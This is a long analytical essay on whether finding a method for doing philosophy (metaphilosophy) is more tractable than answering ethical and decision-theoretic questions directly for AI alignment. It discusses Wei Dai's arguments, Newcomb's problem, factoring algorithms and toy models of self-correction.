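# Is Solving Metaphilosophy Easier Than Solving the Philosophical Questions Themselves?

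## What would it mean to solve metaphilosophy?

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, what it is for and how people should do it. Academic philosophers have worked on it under that name since about 1940, mostly as a small branch of their subject. More recently, some researchers who worry about advanced AI have taken it up. They expect that a very capable AI will have to act on answers to open questions in ethics, metaethics and decision theory, and they doubt that people will find those answers in time. One alternative would be to work out how good philosophy works, give the AI that ability, and let it answer the questions. This saves effort only if the method is easier to find than the answers, which depends a good deal on what counts as finding the method.

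### Object-level questions

An object-level philosophical question is about a subject such as right action or rational choice, rather than about how to answer philosophical questions. For example, people disagree over whether harm to insects matters morally and, if it does, how to weigh it against harm to humans. A government that approves a pesticide acts on some answer to this, even if no one involved has thought about it.

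Metaethics examines what moral thought and talk presuppose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, typical questions are whether there are moral facts and how anyone could learn about them. Despite the prefix, these are still object-level questions, because they concern morality and leave open how philosophers should settle them.

Newcomb's problem is the standard example in decision theory. A very reliable predictor has already filled two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. One argument is that the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000 in either case. The rival argument treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, taking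 the opaque box alone has an expected value of 1,000,000*p* dollars, and taking both has 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000, so taking one box has the higher expected value whenever *p* is above 0.5005. Both calculations are correct, and the dispute is over which of them a rational agent should follow. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks down a survey of professional philosophers, 39% of the 1,071 who answered chose two boxes and 31% chose one. Among the 48 decision theorists in that group, 73% chose two boxes and 21% chose one. This large majority of specialists did not persuade the post's writer, an interested outsider who thought the decision theorists were astonishingly wrong.

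### Why an AI might need the answers

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has argued since 2013 that such questions stand in the way of a good outcome from AI. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (Dai 2013) considers an AI powerful enough to shape the whole long-term future. That AI would have to know which arrangements of matter are valuable, which requires a full solution to moral philosophy. Moral philosophy seems to depend in turn on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. The AI would also need decision theory, epistemology and the philosophy of mathematics, or it could go on making bad decisions for ever. Together these fields cover nearly all of philosophy. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai 2019) concludes that if a good future requires getting many hard philosophical questions right, AI builders have a smaller target to hit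 than it would otherwise appear.

Readers questioned how much philosophy a good future requires. One objected in 2013 that Dai was trying to minimise "astronomical waste", the value lost when the resources of the universe go unused or badly used, which matters so much only to total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. Dai replied that a person who cares only about preventing suffering on the same scale would need an AI with the same answers. That seems right as far as it goes. In 2019 a commenter called William_S raised a harder objection, distinguishing a pretty good future from the best possible one and suggesting that people might need only a modest amount of philosophy to avoid the bad outcomes. Dai granted a significant chance that this was true but thought it unwise to rely on it. If a handful of answers is enough, working on them directly, rather than on a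 method for finding answers, looks much more attractive.

Dai remains worried because of problems like metaethics. In a later post, *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, he wrote that every proposed solution to metaethics rests on flawed or inconclusive arguments, although good research on aligning AI with human values seems to require a correct understanding of what values are. Apart from a lasting pause in AI development, his main hope had been for AIs that are both aligned with humans and highly competent at philosophy.

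### Two uses of the word

Morris Lazerowitz, who said he coined the English word in 1940, defined metaphilosophy in 1970 as the investigation of the nature of philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphilosophy* lists three general questions: what philosophy is, what its point is or should be, and how one should do it. It also lists narrower questions, such as what kinds of evidence suit philosophy, how to understand philosophical disagreement, and whether philosophy should make people happier. Yuri Cath, in his own encyclopedia entry, also titled *Metaphilosophy*, cautions that this is not a well-established or clearly demarcated field in the way epistemology is. Philosophers also disagree about the name. Timothy Williamson prefers "the philosophy of philosophy" because he thinks "meta" suggests looking down on philosophy from outside, whereas he sees the inquiry as more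 philosophy.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes explicit from implicit metaphilosophy. Anyone who defends a philosophical view is committed to some conception of philosophy that leaves room for it, and anyone who uses a method treats it as at least passable. So everyone who works on the object-level questions relies on some method, and the choice is whether to try to spell it out.

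Dai defines metaphilosophy more narrowly and wants more from it. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he started from the idea that philosophy is what people do with confusing questions for which they have no established methodology. He described it as slow, prone to endless debate, and possibly able to handle any problem. Metaphilosophy is then the attempt to use philosophy to find out what philosophy consists of. He saw precedents in the philosophy of science, logic and decision theory, where philosophers studied a whole class of problems instead of one problem at a time.

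Of the academic questions, then, Dai mainly needs an answer to how one should do philosophy, in a form that somebody could build into a machine. Decades of debate about whether philosophy should be a kind of therapy might not help him much. "Metaphilosophy" covers so many questions that the size of the academic literature is a poor guide to how much work has gone into his problem.

### Dai's three options

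In 2013 Dai described three ways the builders of an AI could deal with open philosophical problems, though an actual design might mix them.

Under the option Dai called normative AI, the builders solve all the philosophical problems ahead of time and code in the solutions. This is obviously difficult, given how little philosophers have settled after decades and sometimes centuries of work. Dai's other objection was that the builders would have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI might ever meet. They can foresee some, such as the puzzles that arise when an agent can copy itself, or when an AI radically revises its picture of what the world contains. But a list drawn up now would probably have gaps, and an AI with only a stock of finished answers would have no way to fill them.

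Black-box metaphilosophical AI uses the minds of one or more human philosophers to answer philosophical questions, and its builders need not understand how the philosophers do it. Dai worried that people cannot easily test or debug something they do not understand. He had in mind proposals such as AI researcher Paul Christiano's, in which the AI's goal is whatever a hypothetical process of human deliberation would settle on. Such an AI would need superhuman power before it could start to produce philosophical answers, for instance to gather enough computing power to simulate the people deliberating. Its builders could not safely test it beforehand, and Dai saw no clear reason to expect it to be harmless before it had those answers. One commenter answered that engineers could develop and test simulated human minds in the ordinary way, and could separately check that the AI handles simpler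 black boxes correctly. Dai replied that cruder brain-like AI would probably arrive before faithful simulations of people, so a project that waited for the simulations would come too late.

White-box metaphilosophical AI runs an explicit algorithm for doing philosophy, written by people who understand what doing philosophy is. This would remove both problems above, because the AI could take on questions nobody foresaw and its builders could inspect how it reasons. Dai thought this might be the most promising approach but gave little reason to expect success. He wrote that nobody had strong evidence that solving metaphilosophy was beyond human ability, but only because few people had tried, and he saw no progress or clear hints about how to proceed. At the time, he preferred to make humans smarter first.

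By 2019 Dai had added two scenarios suggested by others. In one, humanity stops technological progress for a while and spends thousands or even millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with help from AIs. In the other, AIs stay under their users' control, and enough users care about philosophy that its questions eventually get answered. Neither requires anyone to solve metaphilosophy before building powerful AI. Dai still found it hard to believe that any of the five scenarios would come about without something going wrong. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the post with Dai, was most optimistic about the scenario with user-controlled AIs, though he said he was very uncertain.

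### What "solved" could mean

Solving metaphilosophy can mean finding an algorithm for doing philosophy, which a white-box AI needs, but people also use the phrase for something less demanding. How feasible the task looks depends on which is meant.

The strictest meaning is an explicit algorithm for philosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai divided philosophical reasoning into proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and updating a hidden state of mind that changes how one proposes and evaluates. An algorithm would have to specify all three, but it would not have to finish. Dai compared philosophy to a type of machine, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can edit its earlier output. Such a machine solves a problem if, after a finite number of edits, its output is correct and never changes again. An observer cannot tell whether the latest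 edit was the last, so even a correct algorithm for philosophy might never indicate that it had reached an answer. Dai's most hopeful point in 2013 about the feasibility of writing such an algorithm was that there was no strong evidence that it is superhumanly hard.

Dai's stated target is somewhat different. In 2019 he described solving metaphilosophy as understanding philosophical reasoning as well as people understand mathematical reasoning. When a commenter pressed him, he said this meant understanding what people are doing, or should be doing, when they do philosophy, as well as they now understand "doing math" or "doing science", and ideally better. Mathematics sets a high standard. Each step of a formal proof follows from axioms or earlier steps by an explicit rule, so two people who disagree about a proof can settle the matter by checking it. Yet this understanding does not provide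 a method for answering every mathematical question. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether a proof of it exists. By analogy, people could reach Dai's target and still have most of their philosophical questions open. They would gain a standard for arguments. One use Dai had in mind was an AI that could distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones.

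The scientific half sets a lower standard. Dai once regarded Bayesian probability with the "universal prior" as an elegant solution to the philosophy of science. The universal prior gives every computer program of *n* bits a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, and the probability of a set of observations is the total weight of the programs that would produce them, so simpler explanations start with more weight. No computer can calculate these probabilities exactly, and Dai has since pointed to problems with this formal account of induction. An understanding of philosophy as good as our understanding of science would therefore be useful but visibly incomplete.

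He has never called solving metaphilosophy easy. In the comments on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he said the work had a small chance of a high return and that he did not expect success before someone builds human-level AI. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he wrote that he was not sure how hard the problem is and was not making much progress on it by himself.

Much of the optimism in the debate instead concerns reliable procedures that nobody fully understands, such as black-box AI. Another example is an arrangement that Dai described in 2019, in which a group of the best AI researchers and philosophers would work in a safe, productive setting, free to delegate and under no time pressure. He admitted that he could not give all the details, but did not think that specifying them was a hugely difficult problem. A commenter proposed building better and better models of philosophical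 reasoning and trusting them once they keep agreeing with one another and with protected human reasoners. Dai thought this was much riskier, because the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had yet thought to test.

*Can AI do philosophy?*, which the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, describes further procedures of this type. In one, human philosophers grade AIs, the best of those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. In another, due to Carl Shulman, developers train AIs on different rules of reasoning, find out which rules do best on checkable questions, and then put the uncheckable questions to the AIs trained on those rules. Neither plan requires a theory of what philosophy is. Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at perhaps 60% that people could, at least in principle, create AIs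 able to work out the truth about major moral issues. That guess has no date attached, so it isn't comparable to Dai's doubts about what a few researchers can achieve in the next several years.

The least demanding meaning is doing philosophy better than human philosophers do. Bentham's Bulldog judged current models' answers to be worse than those of doctoral students but better than those of most undergraduates, and would be surprised if some obstacle in principle kept AIs from surpassing the best humans. I know of no strong argument for such an obstacle either, and the claim that AIs can reach this standard is probably the easiest tractability claim to accept. But meeting this standard would also achieve the least, because an AI can be better than human philosophers and still be wrong about most of what matters. Bentham's Bulldog expected a world run by such AIs to lose most of the future's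 potential value, since even the best philosophers are far from agreeing on the hard questions.

Others also aim at competence without a theory. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai mentioned an acquaintance who thought that ensuring philosophical competence in AI would not be very hard and had an unpublished idea for doing it. A sceptical commenter on the same post doubted that there is a correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences. The commenter compared good philosophy to good optimisation algorithms for neural networks, some of which work better than others, though none solves every problem. Dai agreed that this was a real possibility and wished that more people would study it. Such a sceptic can welcome an AI that does philosophy better than people do and still think there is no algorithm or mathematics-like understanding to find.

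In 2026 Forethought published an interview with Dai on whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. It could easily be that they need a reliable procedure but not an explicit algorithm.

### What "more tractable" means

A problem is tractable when a realistic amount of work is likely to solve it in the time available. Whether the method is more tractable than the answers depends on how much work is needed, how likely that work is to succeed, how wide a range of questions a success would cover, and whether anyone could recognise the success.

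A rough formula combines these factors. Suppose the search for a method takes *C* researcher-years and succeeds with probability *p*, a successful method would answer *n* of the questions that matter, and people would recognise a success with probability *s*. On average, the search yields *psn*/*C* usable answers per researcher-year. Direct work on one question yields *qt*/*c*, where *c* is the number of researcher-years it takes, *q* is its chance of success and *t* is the chance that people would recognise a success. Searching for a method is the better choice when *psn*/*C* is larger than *qt*/*c*.

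Suppose, using invented numbers, that answering a single question would take 100 researcher-years with a one-in-five chance of success. Suppose also that the method has a one-in-twenty chance of success and would cover 20 questions, and that we are equally likely to recognize success in both cases. The method is then worth pursuing if it takes up to 500 researcher-years, although it is four times less likely to succeed. If it would cover only four questions, the limit falls to 100 researcher-years, the same as for one question. The limit rises with the number of questions covered, which makes it attractive to compare a philosophical method to a factoring algorithm that handles any number. The formula leaves out the harm from wrongly accepting a method, which could make many answers wrong at once.

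These quantities are hard to estimate. Dai thought it fairly likely that humanity would need at least a hundred years to solve its philosophical problems directly, even if it stopped to reflect. There is hardly any record of work on metaphilosophy to extrapolate from, since in 2023 he could still find virtually nobody else interested in it. He thought a failed attempt would have some value as evidence that the problem is hard. That might help persuade people to accept sacrifices such as halting technological progress, though he did not expect it to persuade many.

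How many questions a solution to metaphilosophy would cover depends on the kind of solution. A general algorithm would extend to problems nobody has thought of yet. An AI that only argues better than human philosophers might be excellent at finding inconsistencies but no better at choosing starting points, a limit that Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges. Fewer questions would matter if William_S is right that a pretty good future needs only a few answers.

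Recognising success may be the most awkward of the four. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* told Dai that they did not know how anyone could tell that they had solved metaphilosophy. The difficulty is greatest when an AI surpasses its judges. Another Forethought interview covered whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate work beyond one's own competence. But working directly on philosophical questions involves the same difficulty. Philosophers have had Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years, and if one of them has already found the right answer, the others have not been able to agree that it is right. The difficulty of recognising success counts against metaphilosophy only to the extent that it is greater there than for the questions themselves.

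## Why might the method be easier to find than the answers?

Dai's claim for the method has always been modest. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (Dai 2010), he wrote that building an AI that reliably serves human interests seems to require people to solve either most of the outstanding problems in philosophy or metaphilosophy itself, and to do so within decades. He was not optimistic about either, but metaphilosophy seemed "slightly easier, or at least less effort has already been spent on it". Nine years later he wrote only that working on the meta level "seems easier", and he did not expect a solution before human-level AI. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he guessed from comparable fields, such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics, that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades. He guessed that answering the questions directly would take at least a hundred years. Both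 figures are minimums, so they do not show how much easier the method is, or even that it is easier. His reasons are scattered through posts and comments, and some support the claim much less than others.

### The factoring analogy

The 2019 remark came from a discussion of decision theory. Dai doubted that human researchers could settle the subject so thoroughly that an AI would never have to find and fix flaws in its own way of making decisions. A reader asked whether a solution at the meta level would trivially be a solution at the object level too. Dai agreed, and explained that he meant only that the meta level seemed the easier way to reach an object-level solution. He said that someone who needs to factor a large number will find it much easier to look for an algorithm than to factor the number unaided.

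Factoring 8,051 is a small example of how this works. The obvious procedure is trial division, which tries the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until one divides the number exactly. At least one prime factor must be no larger than the square root, about 89.7, so there are at most 24 primes to try. The first that works is 83, the 23rd. But 8,051 is also 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7². Because *a*² − *b*² = (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*), the factors must be 83 and 97. The seventeenth-century mathematician Pierre de Fermat had a general procedure based on this identity. It starts with the first whole number whose square is larger than the target and checks whether that square minus the target is itself a square. If not, it tries the next whole number. For 8,051, the first attempt, with 90, succeeds.

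Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalled being given five minutes to factor this number in a school mathematics contest around 1960. He was sure he could finish the trial division in time, but he suspected a trick and spent a couple of minutes looking for it. He did not find it, started dividing too late, and missed the problem. With one small number and a short deadline, he would have done better to start dividing immediately.

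Over the following decades, better methods made it possible to factor much larger numbers. In 1970 mathematicians could barely factor hard numbers of 20 digits. Pomerance devised the quadratic sieve in 1981, and by 1990 it had reached 116 digits. In 1994 it factored a 129-digit number that, according to a 1977 magazine column, would take 40 quadrillion years to factor. Trial division would have needed more than 10<sup>60</sup> steps. Dai's analogy applies to questions of this kind, where direct work is nearly hopeless and searching for a method can be the better choice even if it is unlikely to succeed. Some philosophical questions may well be like this, since they have resisted direct work for two thousand years.

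However, a clever method may work well on only a few problems. Consider 8,049, which is two less than 8,051. Its factors are 3 and 2,683, and trial division finds the 3 on its second attempt. Fermat's procedure starts at 90 and takes 1,254 attempts to reach 1,343, because 8,049 is 1,343² − 1,340². Pomerance explains that the procedure is quick only when two factors lie close to the square root, which is true of a small fraction of numbers. He adds that at its worst it is far slower than trial division. A way of reasoning that did brilliantly on one famous philosophical problem might also do badly on most others, and its discoverers might not know which ones it suited.

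It took about three centuries to get from Fermat's procedure to a more widely useful one. In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik saw that several remainders can multiply to a square even when none of them is a square. To factor 2,041, he could have subtracted it from each of the squares 46² to 51², leaving 75, 168, 263, 360, 459 and 560. None of these is a square, but 75 × 168 × 360 × 560 is 50,400². A short common-divisor calculation then gives 13 × 157, whereas Fermat's procedure would have needed 40 attempts. Most modern factoring algorithms build on Kraitchik's idea. This history is encouraging about what methods can eventually do, but it also suggests that they can take a long time to find, even in a field with exact definitions. Mathematicians also learned a great deal by experimenting with particular numbers, which gives some support to the objection that a method for philosophy depends on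 first having some of the answers.

The most important difference is that anyone can check a factorisation. Multiplying 83 by 97 takes a few seconds and shows whether the factors are right, however they were found. Pomerance compares factoring to the experimental sciences for this reason, and notes that people can manage well without proving that a method works in general. His own estimate of how long such algorithms take was a conjecture based on an unproved assumption about randomness, but people still used the quadratic sieve. No similar calculation can check an answer about how much the suffering of insects matters, so people would need some other reason to trust a philosophical method before relying on what it produced.

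A second factoring story appeared in 2026 in a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai 2026), a post proposing that humanity go through a long process of fixing its own flaws before it builds extremely powerful technologies. The commenter imagined asking someone to find the prime factors of a number more than 600 digits long, by any process of reflection they liked. The person finds 2 and 7, computes for a century without finding another factor, and then accepts a hint that reveals one. Finally a hypnotist persuades them that the answer is 2 × 2. The commenter argued that even the best process a person can think of may miss crucial information, and that the person has to distinguish helpful information from harmful. The person in the story could discover the mistake by multiplying 2 by 2, but someone persuaded by a bad argument in ethics has no such test.

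Another reader replied that factoring has a goal that is fixed before anyone starts, but questions about what to value may not. On one family of views, associated with David Hume, what is valuable for a person is whatever a suitable process of reflection would lead them to value. If so, choosing a method would largely settle the answer rather than offer a faster route to one that exists independently. The factoring analogy therefore fits best if philosophical questions have answers that do not depend on how people look for them.

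A method is also easier to find when we know what form an answer takes, as in factoring, where it is a list of primes. A draft posted as a comment under *Reminder: Morality is unsolved* distinguishes relatively "technical" philosophical problems, such as decision theory, from others that may matter as much or more. With the technical ones, people can largely see what a solution would look like and need to work out the details. The draft's title names metaethics and metaphilosophy as the central philosophical problems for AI alignment, so metaphilosophy seems to fall outside the technical group. If so, researchers are looking for an algorithm without knowing quite what it should produce. The factoring analogy does show that looking for a method is legitimate and can succeed where direct work never would, but it gives almost no evidence about how hard a method for philosophy is to find.

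### Questions nobody foresaw

Builders who code in a set of answers have to foresee every question the AI will need answered. Dai made this argument in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, and his earlier post illustrates it with the history of probability. Over a few centuries, people went from having no concept of probability to studying gambles and expected value, then to subjective probability, Bayesian updating, expected utility and the universal prior. Dai thought that even the last of these were probably wrong or incomplete. Builders who had coded in the best theory available at almost any point in this history would have coded in a mistake, or at least a gap.

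An AI might be unable to notice such a mistake. The universal prior gives weight only to computer programs. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the world contains some process that no program can reproduce. No program corresponds to *H*, so its prior probability *P*(*H*) is zero. Bayes' rule gives the probability after seeing evidence *E* as

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*),

which is still zero whatever the evidence is. An AI that reasoned only in this way would respond to such a process by fitting longer and longer programs to what it observed, and would never consider the correct explanation. A person can see the problem by thinking about the prior instead of with it. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* concludes that an agent of this kind could be highly intelligent and still incapable of philosophy.

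This is a strong argument against giving a powerful AI only finished answers. The AI, or someone who can correct it, needs a way to handle new questions and reconsider old answers. Dai has also argued that a method might not need to be exactly right, because a nearly correct method might correct itself in a way that a nearly correct decision theory would not.

The need to cover unforeseen questions does not by itself favour white-box AI, because other arrangements could cover them without anyone understanding the method. An AI could refer new questions to human philosophers or to a simulation of them, and either would cover as wide a range as people can. A society that kept thinking and correcting its own flaws over a long period, as Dai now proposes, would also cover them. An explicit algorithm does have the advantage of speed if the AI faces a new question every few minutes, and builders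 could inspect it.

A method for doing philosophy would also have to work on new questions. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggests that philosophy may be a fully general technique for solving problems, because there seems to be no reason to think otherwise. This is weak support, and one commenter disagreed, arguing that philosophers are good at asking questions and at cutting a manageable piece from a large question for some science to work on, but terrible at finding answers. If this is right, the method would cover new questions only by dividing them up, and it is hard to see which science would take over the question of what makes a life worth living. Another commenter replied that philosophers propose answers all the time and merely fail to convince one another. Wide coverage makes a successful method more valuable, but it does not make the method easier to find or recognise.

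### People already do philosophy

One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* thought that automating a task has usually been harder than doing it. Walking is easier than programming a robot to walk, adding numbers is easier than specifying an algorithm for addition, and discovering electricity was easier than solving the philosophy of science to the point where it is clear how a reasoner could have made that discovery and been confident in it. Dai replied that humans already know how to "walk" in philosophy, though very slowly. He therefore did not think these examples showed much about how hard it would be to understand how they do it, or how many more philosophical problems they would have to solve first.

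His reply shows that metaphilosophy studies something that exists. Some process in people's brains and in their arguments with each other has produced philosophical progress, and researchers can study that process. The reply does less to answer the commenter's other point. Having an ability is evidence that something can be done, but not that it is easy to explain how. People walked for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone built a walking robot, and being good at walking did not help much.

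Still, the slowness of philosophy changes the comparison. Walking is nearly effortless for people, so building a robot that walks is much harder than walking. Answering philosophical questions directly may take centuries, so understanding how people do philosophy could be very hard and still take less time.

The argument also depends on people doing philosophy successfully. In 2010 Dai cited the history of probability and decision theory as evidence that they do, and called this success a mystery. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, and it is not obvious how philosophical ability helped people who foraged or farmed. He listed three possible explanations. Nearly all possible minds might have the ability, making agents stuck with a fixed prior unusual. Evolution might have produced it as a side effect of selecting for something else. Or it might be rare, and humans might have been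 lucky.

If nearly every capable mind can do philosophy, AI builders may get the ability without much effort and have less need to solve metaphilosophy. If the ability was a side effect of evolution, researchers might learn about it by studying what evolution was selecting for, but they couldn't count on an AI with a different history having it. If it was luck, humans are the only example available, and they give little guidance on how to produce another. Dai did not know how to tell which explanation is right, and he still had no answer in 2026, when he wrote in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress over a very long period. The same post lists being bad at philosophy, and not understanding its nature, among humanity's main flaws.

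Readers have disagreed about how much progress there is. Several commenters on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* pointed out that philosophy looks less productive than it is because questions tend to leave the subject once answered. One gave the example of mathematical logic, which had separated from philosophy by about 1930. A commenter on the 2026 post put much of humanity's apparent moral progress down to technology, arguing that machines and cheap services have made slavery less useful to the rich and that cameras have made public kindness more rewarding. If that is mostly right, history contains less evidence of good moral reasoning than it appears to. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose book *The Precipice* proposed a similar period of long reflection, was more optimistic in the same discussion. He noted that the progress of the past three thousand years often came when only a tiny number of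 people were free to think about such things.

Even if the progress is real, individuals may not be the ones making it. Another commenter attributed it to ideas spreading gradually through a network of people with different blind spots, who point out one another's errors. In that case, we would have to study a society arguing over many generations, which is much harder to observe or reproduce than one philosopher's reasoning. Dai thinks a machine-learning system would struggle to learn even one philosopher's reasoning, because it could not observe the philosopher's hidden state of mind and would have too few examples of people coming up with new ideas.

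Dai has suggested that philosophy is slow because it handles a wide range of problems. A procedure that can solve every problem in a large class needs at least as much computation as the hardest problem in the class. There may also be no fixed number of rounds of argument that would settle every philosophical question. If this is why philosophy is slow, people could understand it perfectly and find that the best possible method is still slow. Running that method on faster hardware might help a great deal, but it would be a different kind of gain from the one Kraitchik made with factoring.

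People are physical systems, so the human example makes it reasonable to think that some machine could do philosophy at least as well as people do. The example supports copying the ability at least as much as it supports understanding it, and it gives much weaker support to the claim that understanding it is the easier job.

### Understanding the whole class

The commenter who raised walking robots also argued that if people believe running some computation *X* would solve a hard philosophical problem *Y*, they must already know a lot about *Y*, or about a more general class of problems that includes it. Dai thought it quite possible that the general class is easier to understand than *Y* itself, and that understanding the class would let people find a suitable *X* without knowing much about *Y*. He gave the example of people handing a complex decision they hardly understand to an AI programmed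 with a good decision theory.

Suppose a company has to choose among millions of possible delivery networks. The standard rule is to choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of *P*(*s*) × *U*(*a*, *s*) over the possible states of the world *s*, where *P* is probability and *U* measures how good the result would be. Its programmers can understand this rule completely without knowing which network is best. A machine that applies the rule can still find a better network than they could, because only estimation and arithmetic remain.

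Chess also shows that a class of problems can be easier to understand than its members. A program can choose its move by assuming that both sides will play as well as possible from then on. This rule takes one sentence to state and applies to every position. It was the basis of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, though none of its programmers could have beaten him.

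In chess, the general rule is not enough on its own, because no computer can follow every line of play to the end of the game. A program has to stop somewhere and judge which side is ahead. According to a commenter under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Deep Blue examined 100 to 200 million positions a second, but in 2006 another program beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik while examining only about 8 million. The commenter credited much of the improvement to programmers who had worked out what strong players know about positions and built it in. More recent programs have learned to judge positions by playing against themselves, which works because every game ends in a result. A philosophical method would presumably also need judgement, for instance about which intuitions to trust, but there would be no final result to train it on.

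Decision theory is unsettled for some decisions. In most, an action is not evidence about the state of the world, so weighting outcomes by *P*(*s*) gives the same result as weighting them by *P*(*s* | *a*), the probability of the state given the action. In Newcomb's problem the two versions give different answers. An AI with either version might plan delivery networks superbly, but that would not show which version to use in Newcomb's problem. Dai's example works where people already have a good theory of the class of problems, whereas in philosophy they are still trying to find one.

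It is also unclear whether philosophical questions form a class in the relevant sense. Every factoring problem has the same definition, and every ordinary decision has actions, states and outcomes. But Dai describes philosophical questions as the confusing ones for which people have no established method. Questions that share only the lack of a method need not have a common method to discover. A sceptic replying to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* called the concept of metaphilosophy "hopelessly broad", arguing that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem will eventually reach it.

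A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) thought that philosophy has nothing remotely like the universal prior in science or logic and set theory in mathematics, though even those are very imperfect. The post explores Williamson's view that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, philosophers and scientists would share many of their methods, so much of the class may already be familiar. The post considers Dai more likely to be right than Williamson, though not with confidence. At present, the general-class argument defeats the claim that people must understand a philosophical problem before they can find a method that solves it, but to show that the method is easier to find, someone would have to identify what philosophical problems have in common.

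## Does the method have to be exactly right?

If any flaw in an AI's philosophical method could ruin all its later conclusions, its builders would have to find every flaw before switching it on. Dai doubts that anyone could do that for a decision theory, however long they searched. In the 2019 discussion where he made the factoring comparison, he guessed that undiscovered flaws matter less for metaphilosophy, because the correct metaphilosophy might have a bigger basin of attraction than the correct decision theory, meaning that an AI could start further from it and still converge on it.

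A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a self-correcting process reaches the same result, much as rain that falls anywhere in a river's catchment ends up in the river. Dai's evidence was where people seem to start. He thought that the decision theory humans actually use is clearly outside the basin around the correct one, but that their way of doing philosophy is plausibly inside the basin around the correct way.

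This is only indirect evidence about the size of the basins. Evolution did not select for reaching either one, so if people landed in one and missed the other, the one they landed in is probably larger. But that is only one attempt at each, and nobody can be sure that people landed in either without some idea of what correct philosophy looks like.

### Why a flawed decision theory can stay flawed

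An AI that always picks the action that causes the best results takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose it can rewrite its own decision rule tonight. If a reliable predictor will examine it tomorrow and then fill the boxes, it will rewrite itself to take one box, because that will cause the $1,000,000 to be there. If the predictor examined it yesterday, the contents are already fixed, and the change would only lose it the $1,000 in the transparent box. So it becomes an AI that takes one box when the examination comes after tonight and both boxes when it came before, and by its own standard this new rule needs no further changes.

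If taking one box is right in every case, this AI has only partly corrected itself. If taking both boxes is right, an AI that treats its choices as evidence has trouble correcting itself too, because it would see a decision to start taking both boxes as evidence that the opaque box is empty. So whichever theory is correct, an AI that starts with the wrong one has a reason to keep it.

A person who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can be persuaded by an argument for taking one, because people can ask whether their decision rule is any good. A commenter on a later post by Dai described how this ability could let a method correct itself. A system that reasons about values roughly as people do would look for mistakes using its current best guess about what a mistake is. If it started close enough to the right method, it could remove mistakes faster than it introduced new ones. The commenter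 also thought it was harder to be wrong about broad principles of thinking than about specific values.

Alignment researchers make a similar argument about value learning, in which an AI treats its picture of human values as provisional and keeps improving it. According to *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, such an AI converges on human values by design if it starts close enough to them. But the AI can check its picture against what people do and say, and there is much less to check a philosophical method against.

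### A toy model

Suppose that each round of self-correction squares the distance between the method in use and the right one. Starting from 0.9, the distance shrinks to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. Starting from 1.1, it grows to 1.21, 1.46, 2.14 and 4.59. The two starting points are almost equally wrong, but only the first leads to the right method, because the boundary of the basin of attraction is at 1.

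The boundary could be anywhere. If each round takes an error of *x* to *x*²/*b*, the boundary is at *b*. With *b* = 0.8, an error that starts at 0.9 grows to 1.01, 1.28 and 2.05 over three rounds. With *b* = 2, an error that starts at 1.1 shrinks to 0.61, 0.18 and 0.02. In these terms, Dai guesses that *b* is larger for metaphilosophy than for decision theory, and that humanity starts inside the boundary for metaphilosophy and outside it for decision theory. Nobody has measured the starting point or the boundary for either field, and it is not obvious what units to use.

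People using the method would learn little from the first few rounds about which side of the boundary they started on. After three rounds, a start of 0.99 has moved only to 0.92 and a start of 1.01 only to 1.08. They can't see these distances. They see only that they keep changing their minds and that each change looks like an improvement by their current standards, which could be true on either side of the boundary.

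The model also assumes that correction never adds mistakes. Suppose instead that every round squares the distance and then adds 0.1 of new error, from bad arguments or social pressure. The boundary shrinks from 1 to about 0.89, so a method that starts at 0.9 now drifts away, to 0.91, 0.93, 0.96 and then 1.02. One that starts at 0.8 still improves, but it settles at about 0.11 and never reaches zero. If the new error is more than 0.25 a round, no starting point leads to recovery. In this version, the method does not have to be exactly right at the start, but people have to keep new error low.

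A single number is also too simple. The commenter who described the self-correcting system thought that the basin is probably very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. A method that relies a little too much on simple theories might recover easily, but one that discourages criticism might not, because it would need criticism to recover. Several of the human failings Dai lists are of this second type, such as a lack of interest in arguments against one's moral beliefs and powerful people's preference for advisers who agree with them.

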